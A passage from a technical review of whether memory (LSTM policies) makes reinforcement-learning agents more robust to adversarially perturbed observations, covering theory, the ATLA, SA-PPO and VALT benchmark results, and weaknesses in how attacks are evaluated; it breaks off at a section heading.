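These results also hold for an attacked agent. Suppose the agent has a sensor that distinguishes the two states, but the adversary can make it show either state at any time. The last three policies in the table never use an observation, so no attack can lower their values. No memoryless policy can guarantee more than 0 from both starts, because the adversary can show the same state at every step, which recreates the original problem. Remembering a single action raises the guarantee from 0 to 9 out of a possible 10.

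This bears on Russo and Proutiere's inference. Deterministic memoryless policies can indeed fail badly under partial observability, and choosing actions at random can recover part of the loss. But independent random choices cannot make one action depend on another. A policy that picks each action by coin flip is right half the time, while a policy that remembers its last action can be right every time after the first.

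### Why memory cannot lower the best guarantee

The two-state problem is only one case. A general argument shows that the best guarantee with memory is never below the best guarantee without it. It has two premises:

1. Every memoryless policy is also a history-dependent policy, namely one that gives the past no influence on its actions.
2. Against a memoryless policy, an adversary with memory can force no lower reward than the best adversary without memory.

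The second premise follows from Theorem 2 of Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper.

Now take the memoryless policy with the best guarantee, and suppose it guarantees a reward of g. Put the same policy in the larger class and give the adversary memory as well. By the second premise it still guarantees g. The best history-dependent policy guarantees at least as much as any one member of its class, so its guarantee is g or more. In symbols, with V(π, ν) as the value when the agent follows π and the adversary follows ν,

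max over history-dependent π of min over ν of V(π, ν) ≥ max over memoryless π of min over ν of V(π, ν)

and on both sides ν may use the whole history.

The comparison must use the same B(s) and starting condition on both sides, and the agent must commit to its policy before the adversary responds.

By this argument, memory cannot lower the best guarantee, though it may not raise it either. The inequality compares only the best policy in each class, so it does not determine which policy training will find. An LSTM can represent a policy that ignores the past, but training may not find that policy even when it would be safer. The larger class also includes policies that do worse than every memoryless policy, because one false observation makes them act wrongly for the rest of the episode.

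### When the adversary adapts

The belief update needs ν, but a worst-case adversary chooses ν after seeing the agent's policy. If the agent in the lane example assumes that the first report is right 80% of the time, the adversary can make it wrong 80% of the time. If the agent then adjusts its assumption, the adversary can change ν again. The agent's problem is therefore a game rather than a POMDP, and the agent has incomplete information because it sees neither the true state nor how the adversary altered the observation.

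Zhang and colleagues describe an SA-MDP as a kind of robust POMDP, in which one policy has to do well under a whole set of observation probabilities. Computing the best reply to each adversary separately does not produce such a policy. It does give an upper limit:

max over π of min over ν of V(π, ν) ≤ min over ν of max over π of V(π, ν)

On the right-hand side the agent knows ν before choosing its policy, as it did in the gridworld. On the left it does not.

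McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, treat the problem as a game in which the agent commits to a policy first and the attacker gives its best response. They conclude that the best defence depends on history in general, because the agent has only partial information about the state. The attacker's best response must then depend on history too.

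### When the current observation is enough

Li and colleagues assume that a false observation never changes which action is best. Under this assumption, memory adds nothing, even when the comparison includes every randomized and time-dependent policy. A slightly weaker condition is enough: for each observation o, all the true states in which the adversary could show o must share an action that is best when there is no attack.

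In support of the assumption, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* includes tests on four Atari games in which the attacker could change each pixel by one grey level (1/255 of the brightness range). The agents saw only one frame at a time and had no memory. The paper's table compares agents trained to reduce the average error of their value estimates with agents trained to reduce the largest error, and gives the lower of each agent's scores under two attacks.

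| Game | Average error: no attack | Average error: attacked | Largest error: no attack | Largest error: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0 | 33.3 | 33.2 |
| BankHeist | 1,326 | 0 | 1,356 | 1,357 |
| RoadRunner | 43,795 | 0 | 49,500 | 48,050 |

The two attacks may have missed the worst case, but a bound on the network's outputs proved for 95% to 98% of frames that no permitted change would alter the agent's preferred action. Almost all the damage in these games therefore came from badly trained networks, and repairing it took no memory. A ball that moves by one pixel changes some pixels by far more than one grey level, so two frames that require different actions rarely produce the same altered image.

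Positions and speeds vary continuously. Suppose that the possible true states form one connected region, and that all states within ε of one another have the same best action. One can then get from any state to any other in steps shorter than ε without changing the best action, so the same action is best in the whole region. Taken literally, the assumption about nearby states therefore allows only problems in which a single action is always best, unless gaps wider than ε separate the states that need different actions. Game screens can have such gaps, but a car that drifts from the left of its lane to the right has to cross the boundary where the best action changes.

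The 2024 paper treats the states near such boundaries as exceptions and estimates that they make up about ε^d of the state space, where d is the number of dimensions. This appears too low. If the state space is a cube with sides of length 1 and the best action changes halfway along one side, the states within ε of the boundary make up 2ε of the cube, whatever the number of dimensions. With ε = 0.05 and d = 10, that is a tenth of all states, whereas ε^d is about one in ten trillion. The lower estimate would fit if the best action were in doubt only at isolated points, but a boundary between two regions is a surface. The paper's one-dimensional illustration also has an attackable set of size 2ε.

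The share of states is in any case not what matters most. An agent may spend most of its time near a boundary, as a car does in the middle of its lane, and what it loses there depends on how much worse the wrong action is. If values change smoothly, the loss has a limit. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then playing optimally without an attack, and let L be the fastest rate at which Q changes as s changes. An agent that takes the best action for a state within ε of the true one chooses an action at most 2Lε worse than the best. Over an episode, the discounted losses add up to at most

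2Lε / (1 − γ)

No policy can beat the unattacked optimum, so memory can add at most the gap between that optimum and what the best memoryless policy earns under attack. If a shift of ε changes Q by at most 0.001 and γ is 0.99, memory adds at most 0.2.

Small losses can still add up to a large one. For example, the car may be approaching an obstacle in the centre of the road that it can pass on either side. The shortest way round is on the left if the car is left of centre and on the right otherwise. The car moves 0.3 m sideways per step, and ε is 0.5 m. When the car is 0.1 m left of centre, the adversary reports 0.1 m right, so the car moves to 0.2 m right of centre. The adversary then reports 0.1 m left, and the car moves back to where it was. Each move loses almost nothing while the obstacle is far away, but the car ends up hitting it. The formula allows this because Q changes steeply close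 to the obstacle, which makes L large.

One bit of memory solves the problem by letting the car choose a side once and keep to it. A memoryless policy can avoid the crash by always passing on the left, but this makes the detour longer when the car starts on the right. Moving the switching point away from the centre helps only cars that start near the centre, since the adversary can hold a car at the new switching point in the same way.

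An agent may also be able to avoid the places where the adversary can attack. McMahan and colleagues tested this on a 10 × 10 grid with lava cells, where the agent had 20 steps to cross from one corner to the opposite one. It earned 1 for each step at the goal and lost 20 for entering lava. The attacker could act only in two areas near the other corners. The ordinary optimal route earned 3, but it passed through one of these areas, and false observations there reduced the total to −100. Another route passed between the two areas and also earned 3. Memory could not improve on this policy because the route never entered a cell where the agent could be attacked.

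### The cost of computing a defence

Finding the worst attack on a memoryless policy is comparatively easy. McMahan and colleagues showed that the attacker's problem remains an ordinary decision process even if the attacker can change the true state, the observation, the action and the reward in any combination. If the number of possible rewards is finite, the time to solve it grows only polynomially with the size of the original problem. For a policy that uses some of the past, the time also grows with the size of the policy, written out as a table with one row for each history. With 10 possible observations, the table would need 10^20 rows to cover histories of 20 steps, without counting past actions.

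Finding the best defence is much harder. McMahan and colleagues prove that even coming within a fixed margin of the optimum is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do this in every case unless P = NP. This follows from the reduction described at the beginning, because the agent still has to solve a POMDP even if the attack is fixed and known.

Giving up memory doesn't remove the difficulty, since the result still holds when both sides must be memoryless. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites Michael Littman's earlier proof that finding the best memoryless policy for a POMDP is NP-hard, but notes that memoryless policies often perform fairly well in practice.

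False observations are the main source of this difficulty. If the agent sees the true state and the attacker can change only states, actions and rewards, McMahan and colleagues can compute an optimal memoryless defence in polynomial time against an attacker that minimizes the agent's reward. If the episode has a fixed number of steps, they can do so for any attacker goal. Their algorithm works backward from the last step. The attacker sees the agent's actual choice before altering it, so the agent can work out the attacker's reply to each action and choose the action with the best result, and it gains nothing by randomizing. When observations can be false, the agent no longer knows which state it is in, so this calculation no longer works.

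NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and small problems can still be solved. SARSOP handled the gridworld with its fixed adversary, and Kaplowitz and colleagues computed full equilibria for games of a dozen decisions. The control tasks in which researchers have attacked LSTM policies are far larger. For example, each observation in the simulated robot task Ant contains 111 continuous numbers. Without an optimal defence to compare with at that size, nobody knows how far a trained policy falls short of the best possible one.

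## How trained recurrent policies have fared under attack

Researchers who cannot compute the best defence can train policies with and without memory, attack both and compare their rewards. The 2021 experiments by Zhang and colleagues are a good starting point because later work has kept the same tasks and perturbation limits.

### The ATLA experiments

The tasks involve controlling four simulated robots that earn reward mainly by moving forward: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the four-legged Ant, and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. Each robot's observation contains between 11 and 111 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. The adversary could change each number by up to 0.075 on Hopper, 0.05 on Walker2d, and 0.15 on Ant and HalfCheetah.

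All the agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that repeatedly collects fresh experience and uses it to improve the policy slightly. The memoryless agents used a feedforward network with two layers of 64 units. The recurrent agents used an input layer followed by an LSTM layer of 64 units, and training backpropagated errors through up to 100 time steps. ATLA alternated one update of the agent with one update of the adversary.

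Zhang and colleagues then attacked every reported agent in six ways:

- random noise within the limit;
- a critic attack, which follows a network's estimates of how good each action is;
- an action-difference attack, which moves the agent's action as far as possible from its normal choice;
- a snooping attack, which fools a trained imitation of the agent and shows the same false observations to the real one;
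- Robust Sarsa, which trains a value function of its own to find harmful observations;
- a learned adversary, which PPO trains to minimize the agent's total reward.

They tried 30 value functions for Robust Sarsa and between 100 and 200 learned adversaries per agent, and counted the lowest reward.

Because training runs vary a lot, the study trained 21 agents for each setting and reported the one with median robustness. It measured robustness as an agent's lowest reward across four attacks: random noise, the critic attack, the action-difference attack and Robust Sarsa. Learned adversaries, which usually did the most damage, were then tested only on the median agent, so it may not be the median under them.

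The table gives the worst-case rewards. SA-PPO is a memoryless agent trained to change its action only slightly when its observation changes slightly.

| Agent | Memory | Trained against an adversary | Trained for smoothness | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | none | no | no | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |
| PPO | LSTM | no | no | 784 | 1,259 | −513 | −886 |
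| ATLA | none | yes | no | 976 | 2,213 | 33 | 2,170 |
| ATLA | LSTM | yes | no | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 | 2,485 |
| SA-PPO | none | no | yes | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 | 3,028 |
| ATLA with smoothness | LSTM | yes | yes | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

Without adversarial training, memory made little difference. Under attack, the LSTM earned 148 more reward than the policy without memory on Hopper, 173 more on Walker2d and 359 more on Ant, but 226 less on HalfCheetah. All of these agents failed badly, given that they earned between about 2,800 and 7,100 when they weren't attacked. Some rewards were negative because the attack made the robots move backwards.

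With ATLA, the LSTM agents did better on all four robots, by 248, 1,006, 683 and 315, and each gain was larger than the same robot's gain without adversarial training. This would be expected if agents have to be trained to use memory against attacks, since checking an observation against earlier ones earns extra reward only when some observations are false.

Adversarial training also needs a strong adversary. Zhang and colleagues tested an older method that trains a feedforward agent against the critic attack. The agent's worst-case rewards on Hopper and Walker2d were 291 and 733, below those of agents trained without an adversary.

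### How much of the gain is memory?

The ATLA agents with an LSTM also earned more reward than the feedforward ones without an attack (3,487 versus 2,559 on Hopper, 3,920 versus 3,138 on Walker2d, 5,612 versus 4,894 on Ant and 5,766 versus 5,417 on HalfCheetah). Some of their advantage under attack may therefore come from being better at the task. Under attack, the LSTM agent kept a similar share of its unattacked reward to the feedforward agent on Hopper (35% versus 38%) and HalfCheetah (43% versus 40%), and a clearly larger share on Walker2d (82% versus 71%) and Ant (13% versus 1%).

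The networks also differ in size. An LSTM layer with 64 inputs and 64 units has 4 × 64 × (64 + 64 + 1) = 33,024 parameters, while the corresponding feedforward layer has 64 × 65 = 4,160. The whole recurrent policy is between three and seven times as large as the feedforward one, depending on the robot. The learning rates differ too, because Zhang and colleagues tuned them separately for the LSTM agents. On Ant, the LSTM policy's learning rate was six times that of the feedforward policy. Resetting the same LSTM's hidden state to zero at every step would control for size, because the network would have as many parameters but no memory.

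The HalfCheetah result could be due to chance. Each reward is an average over 50 episodes, and the HalfCheetah episodes varied so much that the gap of 315 has a standard error of about 360. The gaps on the other three robots are more than four times their standard errors. However, these standard errors only measure variation between episodes of one agent, not between the 21 agents trained the same way.

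An agent's robustness can also change a lot within a single training run. Zhang and colleagues used Robust Sarsa to attack a Hopper agent that had an LSTM and smoothness training, testing it at several points during training. It earned a reward of 1,089 after 60% of its training, 3,181 after 80% and 2,244 at the end. The final drop of 937 is almost four times the 248 by which the LSTM improved ATLA on Hopper.

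### Smoothness as a rival explanation

SA-PPO uses the training method that Theorem 5 partly supports. For each state s in its training data, the algorithm looks for the permitted observation that changes the agent's action probabilities most, and subtracts a penalty:

κ · max over ŝ in B(s) of D( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) )

D measures how far apart the two sets of action probabilities are, and κ sets the weight of the penalty.

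SA-PPO, which trains a policy for smoothness but gives it no memory, scored higher than ATLA with an LSTM on Ant (2,511 against 716) and HalfCheetah (3,028 against 2,485), but lower on Hopper and Walker2d. It also beat the feedforward ATLA agent on all four robots, although the paper's text claims the opposite for Hopper and Walker2d.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the Ant result to the size of its observations. A network with 111 inputs can go wrong in many more ways than one with 11, and smoothness training addresses such errors directly. If they are right, most of the damage on Ant came from the network's sensitivity to small input changes, which memory does not fix.

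However, smoothness lowered reward when there was no attack. Without an attack, SA-PPO earned only 3,632 on HalfCheetah, about half of what the ordinary PPO agent earned. On Hopper, Zhang and colleagues increased κ, but no value of κ they tried raised SA-PPO's worst-case reward to that of their ATLA agents. At the highest value, κ = 1, SA-PPO's unattacked reward fell to 1,436.

The best agent on every robot combined an LSTM, a learned adversary and smoothness training. On HalfCheetah it earned 4,806 under attack, more than SA-PPO earned when it was not attacked. Adding smoothness training to the ATLA agent that already had an LSTM raised its worst-case reward by 548 on Hopper, 20 on Walker2d, 3,049 on Ant and 2,321 on HalfCheetah. The gains on Ant and HalfCheetah were far larger than those from adding memory to ATLA.

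The table doesn't show how much memory contributed to the best result. Memory, adversarial training and smoothness training can each be present or absent, which makes eight combinations, and the table has six. One of the missing two is a feedforward ATLA agent with smoothness training, which might have done as well as the best agent or much worse.

### A recurrent policy that resisted without adversarial training

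In 2019, Russo and Proutiere reported a clearer benefit of memory in a policy that had never trained against an adversary. They compared DQN (deep Q-network), which estimates the value of each action and picks the highest, with DRQN, a version that has an LSTM in place of one of the network's layers. The tasks were MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and Cartpole, in which a cart balances a pole.

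For each task, they used three DQN policies and one DRQN policy, all of which scored within 5% of a published reference. They trained one attack per task against one of the policies, with a perturbation size of 0.05, then also used it on the others. To test other sizes, they rescaled the perturbation limit without retraining the attack. In their graphs, DRQN loses less of its reward than DQN on both tasks.

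One recurrent policy per task is weak evidence, given how much training runs differ. But the result contradicts the ATLA experiments less than it seems to. The table shows the reward that the two HalfCheetah agents without adversarial training earned under five of the six attacks in the 2021 paper.

| Attack on HalfCheetah | PPO, no memory | PPO with LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 5,486 | 5,395 |
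| Snooping | 1,637 | 4,088 |
| Action difference | 1,836 | 4,768 |
| Robust Sarsa | 489 | 2,899 |
| Learned adversary | −660 | −886 |

If Zhang and colleagues had stopped before the last row, they would have reported that an LSTM makes this robot far more robust even without adversarial training. The pattern is similar but weaker in Ant, where the LSTM agent earned 3,800 to the other agent's 1,759 under the action-difference attack, but both ended below zero under the learned adversary. Russo and Proutiere also used a learned attack, but it chose each false observation from the true state alone, so it could not take the policy's hidden state into account.

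The tasks and algorithms differ as well. MountainCar and Cartpole have a few numbers per observation and two or three possible actions, while the robots' actions vary continuously. A DQN policy switches abruptly from one action to another when their estimated values cross, so a small change in the observation can reverse the direction in which the car is pushed.

Here too, if Russo and Proutiere's DRQN policies happened to be smoother than their DQN policies, smoothness alone could have made them harder to attack. They proved an upper bound on the lost reward, similar to Theorem 5, that is lower for memoryless policies whose action probabilities change slowly with the observation. They also attacked memoryless policies for a version of MountainCar with continuous actions, trained by an algorithm that they describe as producing smooth policies. At a perturbation size of 0.07, the attack cut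 the reward by 13% in that version and by 30% in the version with discrete actions.

### Random noise is not an adversary

A more recent study varies memory more directly, but uses random noise rather than an attack. In *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, Rodić (2025) trained PPO agents with and without an LSTM on CartPole and on a simulated highway where a car has to change lanes and avoid collisions. He trained each agent five times and added independent Gaussian noise to every observation during testing.

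The table shows how much more or less reward the recurrent agent earned than the feedforward agent when both were trained without noise. The thesis reports no noise-free test on the highway.

| Standard deviation of the noise | CartPole | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −229 | – |
| 0.1 | −248 | −4.9 |
| 0.2 | −259 | −6.3 |
| 0.3 | −63 | +2.1 |
| 0.4 | +121 | +4.2 |
| 0.5 | +132 | +3.6 |

The recurrent agent did worse than the feedforward agent under little noise and better under heavy noise. On CartPole, the feedforward agent's return fell from nearly 500, the maximum, to about 160 as the noise increased. Judging by the differences in the table, the recurrent agent scored roughly 270 without noise and 290 under the heaviest noise, so it had never learned to balance the pole well. Its LSTM had only 10 units, and all agents trained for just 100,000 steps.

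Rodić's summary measure is hard to interpret because it divides the average return over all noise levels by the return without noise, which favours agents whose return without noise is low. This is partly why the plain recurrent agent gets the highest score on CartPole. The same problem affects the comparison between Zhang and colleagues' Walker2d agents that had no adversarial training. The LSTM agent kept 45% of its reward under attack and the feedforward agent kept 24%, but the LSTM agent earned far less without an attack (2,785 against 4,472), and their worst-case rewards differed by only 173.

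Rodić also trained agents with noise in their observations. The thesis gives the amount of training noise as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, and its results and conclusion differ on which agent was the most robust. It therefore does not settle whether memory still helps agents trained with noise.

The gain under heavy noise is still plausible. A CartPole episode ends when the pole leans by more than about 0.21 radians, so under noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, a single reading gives almost no information about the angle. Independent errors partly cancel, so averaging four readings of an unchanging quantity halves the typical error. But an adversary can push every reading in the same direction, and averaging does not remove that error.

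On HalfCheetah, random noise within the limit lowered the score of the PPO agent with an LSTM from 5,609 to 5,395, while a learned adversary with the same limit lowered it to −886. Coping with noise therefore does not show that an agent can cope with an attack, and Rodić himself leaves adversarial perturbations to future work.

### Later agents without memory

By 2025, agents without memory had overtaken the recurrent ones on some of the four robots. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) attacked both kinds of agent with the same perturbation limits as the ATLA experiments. Each agent faced eight attacks: random noise, the action-difference attack, a gradient attack on its value estimates, Robust Sarsa and four learned adversaries.

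The recurrent agents used PPO, and most of the memoryless agents used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience and rewards the agent for acting somewhat randomly. The table gives the lowest average reward across the attacks for the agent with the median result.

| Agent | Memory | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA-PPO | LSTM | 1,806 | 2,359 | 2,408 | 3,504 |
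| Robust-PPO (smoothness) | LSTM | 1,528 | 281 | 3,196 | 2,839 |
| WocaR-PPO | none | 1,575 | 3,791 | −637 | 1,566 |
| SAC, ordinary training | none | 2,979 | 337 | −1,953 | −51 |
| Robust-SAC (smoothness) | none | 2,947 | 5,180 | 68 | 2,026 |
| SAC-PPO (learned adversary) | none | 3,198 | 1,343 | −354 | 1,823 |
| VALT-EPS | none | 3,212 | 3,442 | 1,487 | 4,647 |
| VALT-SOFT | none | 2,986 | 4,981 | 2,757 | 3,584 |

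WocaR-PPO estimates the worst value an attack could cause and trains the policy to raise it. The two VALT agents, the paper's new method, also train on false observations but compute them from the agent's own value estimates, which avoids training a separate adversary through further trials. VALT-EPS mixes random observations with the worst one that a short search finds. VALT-SOFT trains a network to produce harmful observations more often than harmless ones. The ATLA and VALT agents also had smoothness training, except on Walker2d.

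On Hopper, every SAC agent beat every recurrent agent, including the SAC agent that had no robust training, which scored 2,979 under attack and 3,199 without one. On Walker2d, the memoryless Robust-SAC agent scored 5,180 under its worst attack, more than any PPO agent scored there without an attack. A stronger attack might lower these figures, but against the attacks used so far, a policy did not need memory to do well on either robot.

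Nakanishi and colleagues point to the randomness that SAC encourages, which earlier theory had shown makes agents robust to changes in the environment and the rewards. A plausible reason it also helps here is that false observations do harm by causing mistakes, and an agent that often acts slightly wrongly in training has to find a way of moving that survives small mistakes. They illustrate such caution with a traveller who can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. In fog, the wide bridge is safer, even for someone who remembers nothing of the way there. On the other three robots, the ordinary SAC agent collapsed despite the randomness in its training.

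The results on HalfCheetah and Ant are less clear. On HalfCheetah, VALT-EPS scored 4,647, against 3,504 for ATLA with an LSTM and smoothness. But when Zhang and colleagues trained that kind of agent, it scored 4,806 under their own attacks. On Ant, the recurrent Robust-PPO agent did best with 3,196, ahead of VALT-SOFT with 2,757. VALT-SOFT's lowest score came from a gradient attack on the action values that SAC learns, which PPO agents do not have. Without that attack, its lowest score was 3,088, close to the recurrent agent's.

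The memoryless VALT agents trained for 0.5 to 3 million steps, depending on the robot, while the ATLA agents trained for 10 or 20 million, including the adversary's share. However, the SAC networks had two layers of 256 units, four times as wide as the PPO networks of 2021. The two groups differ in memory, algorithm and network size, so the table cannot isolate the effect of memory.

Robust-PPO fills one of the two gaps in the 2021 experiments, because it combines an LSTM with smoothness training and trains without an adversary. Nakanishi and colleagues found their version more robust than earlier published ones and thought the LSTM was the likely reason. The closest check is to compare it with SA-PPO from 2021 under the four kinds of attack both papers used: random noise, action difference, Robust Sarsa and an adversary trained by PPO.

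| Smoothness training, no adversary | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory (Zhang and colleagues) | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 | 3,028 |
| LSTM (Nakanishi and colleagues) | 1,528 | 4,097 | 3,196 | 2,839 |

The LSTM agent is ahead on three of the four robots, which fits their guess. But they also retuned the smoothness penalty and trained their agents for 5 million steps instead of 2 million on every robot except Ant. The lead on Walker2d also disappeared when they trained the adversary with SAC instead of PPO, which brought the LSTM agent's score down to 293.

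The other gap is a memoryless agent with both a learned adversary and smoothness training. SAC-PPO, which had both on Ant and HalfCheetah, is only a rough substitute. It earned −354 and 1,823 there, far below the 2,408 and 3,504 of ATLA with an LSTM. The two agents used different algorithms, so the difference is not good evidence for memory. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect it arose because an agent and its adversary are hard to keep in balance when they learn in turns. On Hopper, SAC-PPO had neither memory nor smoothness training, yet it earned 3,198 and the recurrent ATLA agent 1,806.

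## Whether recurrent policies are robust or only harder to attack

Each worst-case reward measured in these experiments has two parts:

measured worst case = true worst case + damage that the attacks missed

An LSTM may raise an agent's score under attack by making the agent more robust or by making damaging attacks harder to find. On HalfCheetah, for example, ATLA scored 315 points higher under attack with an LSTM than with a feedforward policy. If the attacks missed 400 points of possible damage on the LSTM agent but only 50 on the feedforward agent, the LSTM agent's worst-case score would actually be 35 points lower. Nobody has measured how much damage the attacks missed on either agent.

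### How memory can hide a weakness

A small invented example shows how far the measured worst case can be from the true one. A drone hovers at a fixed point and earns 1 for each step it stays put. The adversary can shift the drone's position reading slightly to the left or right. The drone's policy remembers the previous reading and keeps the drone still if the new one matches. If the two differ, the drone makes a quick correction that earns nothing and ends where it began. With γ = 0.9, the rewards are as follows.

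| Adversary | Discounted reward |
|---|---|
| Shows the same side at every step | 10 |
| Picks a side at random at every step | 5.5 |
| Shows the opposite of the reading that the drone remembers | 1 |

The drone's true state never changes, so an adversary with a fixed, deterministic rule from true states to observations always shows the same side and does no damage. A researcher who tried only such attacks would report a perfect score for a policy whose worst-case score is a tenth of that. This can't happen with a memoryless policy because, by Theorem 2, one of these fixed rules is the worst attack.

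Against a recurrent policy, the adversary has to plan over pairs (s, h), where h is the hidden state just before the new observation. If the adversary shows ŝ, the hidden state becomes h′ = f(h, ŝ), and the agent draws its action from π(h′). The value under the worst attack is then

Ṽ(s, h) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a|h′) Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′, h′) ]

The false observation affects this value through the action the agent takes now, π(a|h′), and through the hidden state the agent carries into the next step, Ṽ(s′, h′). An attack chosen only to cause the most harmful immediate action does not account for its effect on later steps through h′.

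McMahan and colleagues give the same construction for a victim with a finite memory that drops its oldest entry when a new one arrives. An LSTM has no fixed rule for dropping entries, and its hidden state is continuous, so the adversary cannot list all the pairs and has to approximate. In the ATLA experiments, the LSTM's cell state and previous output held 64 numbers each. Including them enlarges the adversary's state from 11 numbers to 139 on Hopper and from 111 to 239 on Ant.

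### What an adversary must infer if it cannot see h

An adversary that can't compute h from the victim's weights faces a POMDP in which h is the unobserved part of the state. It has to estimate h from the false observations it has shown the victim and the actions the victim took in response. In the drone example, the adversary has to discover that the policy compares successive readings, and then remember which side it showed last.

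An attacker learns less from watching a trained LSTM's actions, because two hidden states can lead to the same action now and to different actions much later. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025), a single noisy observation could still change a recurrent policy's choice 100 steps later. An adversary that learns by trial and error therefore has to connect a false observation with damage that appears long afterwards.

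Access to a victim's internal activity makes attacks easier to learn, at least in a related setting. In *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman (2022) trained adversaries to play simulated football against fixed victims. Some adversaries saw only the game, while others also received the activations of a late layer in the victim's network. Over 20 runs of each kind, the second group learned faster and ended up stronger (p = 0.00001).

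These victims had no memory beyond the last four frames, and the adversaries could see the same frames. A hidden state also contains information about the past that an adversary may have lost, so access to it might help the adversary even more. However, the football adversaries acted as opposing players in the game and did not falsify observations.

### How thoroughly the ATLA experiments searched

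Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of the problem by giving the learned adversary an LSTM whenever the victim had one. They trained 100 to 200 adversaries per agent, with different learning rates and incentives to explore. In *ATLA robust RL*, the code released with the paper, they warn that this attack can be sensitive to such settings.

The adversary still did not receive h. In the algorithm as printed, its input is the true state, and it draws each perturbation at random around a learned value. If the LSTM version works the same way, the adversary's input doesn't include the exact observations the victim received, so it can't reconstruct h exactly, even if it retains the true states perfectly.

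Zhang and colleagues call their attack "optimal" in quotation marks because a neural network only approximates the optimum. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) agree in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* that the attack pursues the right objective, but argue that learning it may become intractable when observations are large, because the adversary has to choose every number in the false observation. Their own attack learns which direction to push the victim's action, then separately calculates an observation that pushes it that way. They report that it did more damage than earlier attacks in Atari games and simulated robot tasks. Their analysis covers only policies that act on the current observation, and a hidden state would make this already difficult search harder.

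### An inconsistency in the results

The ATLA results help check whether the learned adversary found an optimal attack, which would do at least as much damage as any other attack with the same limit. Robust Sarsa forced a lower reward than the learned adversary in 4 of the 12 rows for LSTM agents and 1 of the 16 rows for feedforward agents. This count is new, as are the standard errors below, which are calculated from the variation between episodes.

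| Robot and agent | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, PPO with LSTM | 1,259 | 1,523 | 264 | 181 |
| Walker2d, ATLA with LSTM | 3,219 | 3,463 | 244 | 215 |
| Walker2d, ATLA with LSTM and smoothness | 3,239 | 3,663 | 424 | 161 |
| HalfCheetah, ATLA with LSTM and smoothness | 4,806 | 5,058 | 252 | 133 |
| HalfCheetah, ATLA without memory | 2,170 | 2,709 | 539 | 297 |

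If these gaps are real, the learned adversary missed at least that much damage, and it did so more often when the victim had memory. A plausible reason is that Robust Sarsa works through the victim's own network, which it has to run from the current hidden state to predict how a recurrent victim will react. The learned adversary treats the victim as a black box and has to infer the reaction from experience.

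The evidence is weak, though. Only one of the five gaps exceeds two standard errors. If the 28 rows were independent, at least four of the five inconsistent ones would fall among the LSTM agents by chance about 9% of the time. But the rows are not independent, since three of the five inconsistent ones involve Walker2d. On the other three robots, 1 of 9 LSTM rows and 1 of 12 feedforward rows are inconsistent.

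Poor tuning of the adversaries could also explain the Walker2d results. For all three LSTM agents on that robot, the search for adversaries centred on a learning rate of 0.03 for the adversary's value network, which predicts future reward. This rate is three times the highest used for any other agent in the comparison, and at least a hundred times the rates for the feedforward agents on Walker2d. The high rate alone may have made the adversaries learn badly.

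The count also doesn't measure damage that both attacks missed. In the eight LSTM rows where the learned adversary did more damage than Robust Sarsa, that damage may have been close to the true worst case or far below it.

For the agents that combine an LSTM, ATLA and smoothness, Zhang and colleagues' code page lists the learned adversary's results as the "strongest attack" on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, but the paper gives the lower Robust Sarsa figures as the worst case. Using the code page's numbers therefore overstates the measured worst-case figures by 424 on Walker2d and 252 on HalfCheetah.

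### Weaknesses in the statistics

The ± figures in the ATLA tables measure only the variation between episodes of a single trained agent, so even with a perfect attack, it would be uncertain how far the comparisons generalize.

Zhang and colleagues report the median of their 21 agents and advise others to train at least 10. This protects against reporting a lucky run, but the median is itself uncertain, and they could have estimated that uncertainty from the agents they already had. Whatever the distribution of results, the 6th and 16th of 21 ranked agents enclose the true median with about 97% confidence. Reporting those two agents' scores as well would show whether a lead of 248 on Hopper or 315 on HalfCheetah is large compared with the variation between training runs.

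According to the paper, Zhang and colleagues picked the median agent using four attacks that didn't include the learned adversary, though the code page mentions six attacks. A likely reason for leaving it out is that attacking all 21 agents fully would have required training 2,100 to 4,200 adversaries per setting.

But the ranking may be a poor guide to performance under the strongest attack. The reported HalfCheetah agent with an LSTM and no adversarial training earned at least 2,899 under all four ranking attacks, but −886 under the learned adversary. If agents rank very differently under the two kinds of attack, the "median" agent is closer to a random pick from the 21, and training so many agents gives much less protection against reporting an unrepresentative one.

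It is unclear how well the attack in Russo and Proutiere's comparison carries over to other perturbation sizes and other policies. For limits other than 0.05, they only rescaled the perturbation, although another direction might have done more harm. They reply that the attack seems to generalize well across sizes, and that separate graphs for each policy show no real difference. This is good evidence that the attack transfers, but it doesn't show how much more damage a retrained attack would have done, or whether retraining would have hurt DRQN more than DQN. If they trained the attack against a DQN policy, the comparison is biased in DRQN's favour.

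Attacks can miss damage on memoryless agents too. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that Korkmaz (2023) found the best robust agents for Atari games were still susceptible to perturbations in directions that do not depend on the particular policy. Discounting only the LSTM results would therefore be wrong. A fair comparison has to find out how much damage the attacks miss on both kinds of agent.

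### Do newer attacks use the hidden state?

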